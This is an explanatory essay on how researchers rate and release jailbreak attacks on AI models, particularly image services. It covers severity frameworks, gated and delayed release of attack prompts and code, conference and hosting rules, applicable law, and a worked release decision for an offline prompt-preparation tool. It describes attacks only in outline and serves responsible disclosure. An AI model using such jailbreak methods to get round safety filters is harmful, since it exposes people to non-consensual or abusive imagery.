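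That rule makes sense for deciding which report to handle first. It also favors Anthropic. If less capable models could do everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic says, then the finding that took its best public model offline probably added no capability and so had zero severity under the rule. Developers as a group could benefit too. Once one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that gets the same help from any other company's model scores zero, even though the total danger has grown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want a standard that no single vendor controls.

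The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*, so developers are still writing the criteria for grading their own failures, but several are now involved instead of one. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework uses four similar criteria, each scored from zero to three, and that capability gain again counts most. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero is not necessarily harmless, but should be dealt with through ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

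### What a scale for prohibited images would have to measure

Both frameworks cover cyber misuse, and their most important criterion, how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, would not work for images. Anyone with a suitable computer can already make sexual pictures with an open-weight model and no filters, so a jailbreak of a commercial image service would usually add little and rate zero on the cyber scale. But the former colleague in the earlier example is just as humiliated even if the persistent evader could have used another program.

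A scale for images would have to put harm to people in place of capability gain, and adapt most of the other criteria.

| Cyber criterion | Possible question for images |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How badly could the picture hurt someone, and is a real person recognisable in it? |
| Breadth | Does the technique work for many people and many kinds of prohibited picture? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How likely is an unskilled user to get a usable picture before losing the account? |
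| Discoverability | Is the technique public or easy to find? |

The harm score would need to set a minimum for the overall rating. A technique that produced sexual images of children should rate as critical even if it worked rarely and for only one kind of request. Reviewers would also have to assign that rating without the usual evidence, because the finder couldn't lawfully send them the images.

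Breadth would matter less than it does in cybersecurity, since a stalker needs only one victim and one picture. The chance of success per account would matter more. In the earlier example, the evader's chance fell by about two-thirds when the service suspended accounts sooner. A jailbreak's severity would therefore depend on how quickly the service suspends accounts, so a rating would have to specify the service and date as well as the model.

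## What is released, to whom and under which rules

After warning the developer, researchers still have to decide what to publish. A paper about an attack can include the finding, the method, the code, the inputs that worked, the outputs they produced and a list of affected services. These differ in how much they help readers and misusers, so researchers can decide on each one separately.

| Part | What a reader needs it for | What a misuser gains |
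|---|---|---|
| Finding | Judging how serious the failure is, given the attempts, dates, judge and threat model | The knowledge that an attack is possible |
| Method | Judging whether the result makes sense, and building an independent version | A starting point, for someone skilled enough to use it |
| Code | Repeating the preparation and finding mistakes in it | A working tool that takes far less skill |
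| Working inputs | Running the same test again | An attack to paste in, until filters block it |
| Outputs | Checking the judge's decisions | The prohibited content itself |
| Affected services | Knowing which products the claim covers | Advice on where to try first |

Attack prompts that worked in testing are better evidence about a downloaded model than about a live service, because the service may have changed before the paper appears. Someone who wants to misuse the service can still try the prompts and loses nothing if they fail.

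Decisions about what to release also affect each other. Withholding prompts achieves little if public code can generate more, as with Ring-A-Bell. If a paper prints ten working prompts, withholding the code achieves less, at least until the services block them.

Researchers who withhold their prompts can still publish a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the fingerprint, so anyone who receives the prompts later can confirm that nobody has altered them since publication, but not that they worked. Researchers who withhold the pictures can publish a list of the judge's labels instead. Readers can use the list to recalculate the success rate, but not to find the judge's errors.

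### Four forms of release

In a full release, everything becomes public at once, so anyone can check or improve the work without asking permission. LinkPrompt, a 2024 attack on language models, comes close. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on language-model security, records that the LinkPrompt paper discussed misuse and that the attack's code is public.

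Delayed release withholds material until a flaw is fixed or an agreed date arrives. In the best-known early case, OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, the largest last. Lent and colleagues report a more recent case, in which Carlini and colleagues (2024) told OpenAI about a weakness that left its products open to attack, and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. A delay helps most when somebody can use it to fix a flaw, as OpenAI did in the second case. GPT-2 had no single flaw to fix, so the extra months were mainly useful for studying misuse and improving detectors.

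Gated release gives material only to vetted applicants. The University of Washington team initially offered the largest version of Grover, its fake-news generator, to researchers who applied. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) describes a program that generates jailbreak prompts. Its developers warned the companies concerned before publishing and gated the prompts, distributing them only for research.

*ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, leaves the successful prompts out of both the paper and the public code. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask the author for them. Summaries of two of the test objectives are available only to "verified AI safety researchers", but the disclosure statement doesn't explain how the author verifies them.

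The author notified none of the three companies, because the general strategies were already well known and the tests had revealed no new technical flaw. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the decision to withhold the prompts. If the exact wording is useful enough to misusers to justify withholding it, it would probably help the developers too, and sending it to them would take little effort.

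The most restrictive form of release is to publish only a description of the attack. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) explains how its attack works and how its developers evaluated it, but only the affected providers receive the full collection of successful prompts. Outsiders therefore can't rerun those prompts, and the providers, who can, have an interest in the result. No human judge checked most of the results either, because the developers relied on automated scoring, partly to spare people from reading harmful answers. The paper's case for publishing also assumes that defenders will use what it describes.

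These forms can apply to different parts of the same work. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) publishes its method and some examples, while its developers keep their results within the team and promise to delete the harmful outputs when the research ends. Deletion protects people from the content, but it also prevents anyone from re-evaluating the same outputs later with a better judge.

### What researchers had been doing

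Lent and colleagues surveyed how researchers made these choices when there were few firm rules. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, for "security" combined with terms for particular attacks, such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They chose 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, and deliberately left out preprints.

For each paper, the researchers recorded whether it presented an attack, a defence or both, whether it discussed ethics or misuse, whether it reported coordinated disclosure, whether its code was available, and which languages and models it involved. When a paper had no ethics section, they read the introduction, limitations and conclusion, then searched the rest for relevant words.

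Of the 80 papers Lent and colleagues surveyed, 41 didn't discuss ethics. About 37% mentioned possible misuse, and 36% had no usable public code. None reported notifying an affected developer before publication. Lent and colleagues didn't record harm minimisation as a separate item, so we can't tell from the survey how many papers practised it. They give examples, such as a team that planted fake private data in a model so that its attack wouldn't expose anyone's real data.

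None of the papers mentioned notifying a developer, though some researchers may have done so without reporting it. Notification would also have achieved less for the many papers on BERT and RoBERTa, older models that anyone can download and that no provider can repair for everyone. Lent and colleagues counter that Google and Meta still distribute official versions, so researchers could have told them. Papers on newer commercial models did not mention notification either.

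The survey lists papers on adversarial attacks, which trick a model with altered text. Of the 22 papers that presented only an attack, 18 released code, compared with three of the nine that presented only a defence. Eleven of the 18 attack papers with code didn't discuss misuse. In this group, attack tools were easier to obtain than defences. The numbers are small, and the search terms didn't include "jailbreak", so the same may not hold for attacks on the safeguards of chatbots or image services.

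Lent and colleagues criticise papers for not mentioning contact with developers and for not releasing code. They advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to report this in the paper. They also want demonstration code released where appropriate, because attackers will take the time to rebuild a tool and busy defenders may not. The claim about attackers is plausible for a criminal group with engineers, but much less so for the persistent evader. Researchers who withhold code should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

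### What conferences now require

Security conferences have since written rules for both sharing and harm, but the rules differ between conferences. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS) and interviewed 20 researchers, and found that the conferences' approaches to ethics still differed. When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would lead researchers to treat ethics as a formality, including by having language models write their ethics sections.

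USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for papers at its 2027 conference. Under its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), the appendix is only "strongly encouraged", though reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds. Authors must explain how readers can get their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other files behind a paper, or why they can't. Researchers who withhold an attack tool therefore have to explain why, but those who release one don't automatically have to justify that decision.

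The duty to share can conflict with the duty to limit harm. In its *Ethics and open science policy* for the 2026 conference, USENIX threatened to reject papers, even after conditional acceptance, if their authors didn't share their artifacts publicly and permanently. On its own, this rule would force researchers to publish a dangerous tool. The call for artifacts for the same conference allowed exceptions for ethical concerns, such as those raised by zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Authors still had to share all their other artifacts.

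The 2027 rules list "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep an artifact from the public. USENIX still asks authors to submit such material to the reviewers if they can, so that someone independent can examine it. This resolves much of the conflict, although readers have to trust the reviewers. It also weakens any restrictions on access, because authors must keep the review anonymous by sharing files through links that don't track visitors, and so can't know who has downloaded the tool. The conference relies on the reviewers' duty of confidentiality instead.

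ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* has similar rules. Authors may withhold an artifact because of "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely", though the conference encourages them to provide a redacted or partial version. Reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim without the missing material and don't find the reason for withholding it convincing. Papers on attacking machine learning must also normally include a threat model, and collections of trial-and-error examples are out of scope.

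IEEE S&P puts more weight on harm. For its 2027 conference, papers that present new attack tools should discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them to cause harm. Authors must tell the affected companies about a vulnerability before the deadline for answering reviewers, except in unusual cases. A research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag. The conference strongly encourages authors to share artifacts but does not require it.

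However, IEEE S&P also awards badges to papers whose artifacts its evaluators have checked. For a badge, it accepts a delayed release, such as "exploits under embargo", but not proprietary artifacts that will never become public. A team that planned to permanently restrict access to its tool would probably not qualify.

Machine-learning conferences use checklists to address what authors release. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, had a question about open access to data and code, and another about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no to the first if they gave a reason. None of these conferences sets a threshold for how dangerous a tool must be before its authors may withhold it, so reviewers at two conferences could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

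### What hosting platforms allow

Researchers who publish code on GitHub must follow its rules on exploits. GitHub revised these in 2021, after it removed a demonstration attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server and security researchers objected. The rules allow research into vulnerabilities and exploits, as well as "dual-use" material, which can help both defenders and attackers. They forbid using GitHub itself to support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware from it. GitHub can also restrict material in rare cases of widespread abuse.

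GitHub is stricter about sexual images. It bans projects designed or promoted for making intimate images of people without their consent. A tool that tests whether an image service will produce nudity could therefore fall under either this ban or the less strict rule, and which one applies may depend on how its developers present it. Instructions that used a celebrity as the example would be hard to defend as security research, even if the code were the same as in a respectable test.

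Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. It also lets owners require users to request access to their files. Owners can ask for contact details and approve requests automatically or one by one. Automatic approval mainly creates a record of who downloaded the files, while individual approval can keep some people out if the owner checks who they are. Neither prevents an approved user from uploading a copy elsewhere.

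### When the tool itself is illegal

Many laws against breaking into computers also cover the tools. In the UK, under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending someone to use it for crimes such as unauthorised access. It is also an offence to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The section, as Parliament added it in 2006, has no defence for research. Researchers who publish a tool to help defenders don't intend a crime, but they might find it harder to deny that they believed a crime was likely, especially if their own paper predicted misuse.

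EU law has a narrower test. Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish people who distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crimes, if they act without right and intend it to be used to commit one. The similar offence in the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime explicitly doesn't cover tools for authorised testing or for protecting computers.

US copyright law also bans supplying tools designed primarily to circumvent access controls, under Section 1201. The exemptions granted every three years let researchers circumvent such controls themselves, but not supply the tools to others. In its 2024 decision on Section 1201, the Copyright Office took the view that jailbreak prompts probably don't circumvent access controls. That view should also help a program that only writes prompts, but not one that forges login details.

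It is unclear how far any of these laws applies to an offline attack tool, because each depends on an underlying wrong. If sending a jailbreak through one's own account isn't unauthorised access, then a program that prepares the jailbreak isn't a tool for unauthorised access either. Courts have not yet settled this.

The UK's new offence on child sexual abuse images depends more on what a tool was designed to do than on the intent of the person who has it. Once in force, it will cover making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create such images or help create them, with a maximum sentence of five years. A general image model shouldn't meet that description, but one retrained to produce abuse images would. A set of prompts refined for the same purpose could also meet it, whatever the refiner's motive. Independent researchers without ministers' permission can't rely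 on good faith as a defence.

The EU's AI Act will ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act's earlier prohibitions apply to putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Some of them cover a system's effects as well as its objective, so a system may be prohibited even if its developer had good intentions.

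The Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. A laboratory that tests a system privately therefore faces less legal risk than one that publishes it. A list of prompts is hardly an AI system, but an attack tool that uses a language model to write prompts might be one.

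### A release decision, part by part

Suppose a university team has built a tool that prepares prompts offline, using a text encoder shared by three image services. With the providers' permission, the team sent each service 100 prompts, ten times each, to test whether it would generate nude images of invented adults. Service A did so in 6% of attempts, B in 4% and C in 3%. The team reported this to all three providers 90 days ago. A and B have since improved their filters, and in a repeat test their rates fell to 0.5% and 1%. C hasn't replied, and its rate hasn't changed.

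The team first checks whether a release would be lawful, because an unlawful one isn't worth weighing. Its tool lets users enter any subject, including children. The team never tested the tool on that subject or designed it for that use, but a version that accepts it could still help someone commit a serious crime. The team therefore removes the choice of subject from every copy it might share, leaving only the subject it tested, and asks the university's lawyers to check the result. A skilled programmer could still put the option back, which is a reason not to make the code public.

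It then lists everyone the release could affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that publishing research can do harm, for example by giving malicious people tools and methods. The people at risk here include anyone whose likeness could end up in a picture, and they have no say in whether the tool is released. Providers and other researchers would benefit from the tool. Ordinary users might benefit from safer services, but could also have more of their harmless requests refused.

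| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Public, with every count, date and version | Readers can judge the claim, and misusers learn little |
| Method | Public in outline | Specialists can assess it, but a novice can't run it |
| Code | Scoring program public, attack tool gated | Anyone can check the calculations without getting the attack |
| Working inputs | Providers and reviewers only, with a public hash | The providers need them for testing, and anyone else could paste them in |
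| Outputs | Labels public, pictures stored securely for a year and then deleted | A second judge can check a sample first |
| Affected services | All three named | Customers can see which providers acted |

The team needs a written standard for deciding who gets access to the tool, and more than one person to apply it. The team asks applicants for a research purpose, a named supervisor or equivalent referee, and a promise not to pass the tool on. Accepting a referee instead of a supervisor gives independent researchers a chance to qualify, but some capable ones still won't.

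The team also has to decide how many people should receive the tool. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% with 40 recipients and 87% with 200. In the earlier example, publishing a tool gave 950 more people a working attack. If a leak did the same, sharing the tool with 40 people would add about 315 misusers on average, a third of the harm of a full release, and that harm would probably come later. Sharing it with 200 would remove most of this advantage, so the team limits access to 40 recipients for the first year.

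If the team submits its paper to USENIX Security, it can give reviewers the whole tool and cite adversarial risk as the reason for not releasing it publicly. If it chooses IEEE S&P, it will probably have to forgo an artifact badge unless it commits to a later public release. The team agrees to reconsider its restriction on access after a year, or sooner if someone else publishes an equivalent tool, because the restriction would then keep out honest researchers without stopping many misusers.

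Naming service C is the hardest decision, because its filters still fail. The team names it because 90 days was enough warning and C's customers should know about the failure. The name doesn't help the persistent evader much without the prompts or the tool. If C had produced nude pictures in response to 3% of ordinary requests, the evader would need only the name to get them, and the team would have reason to leave it out until C had fixed the problem.
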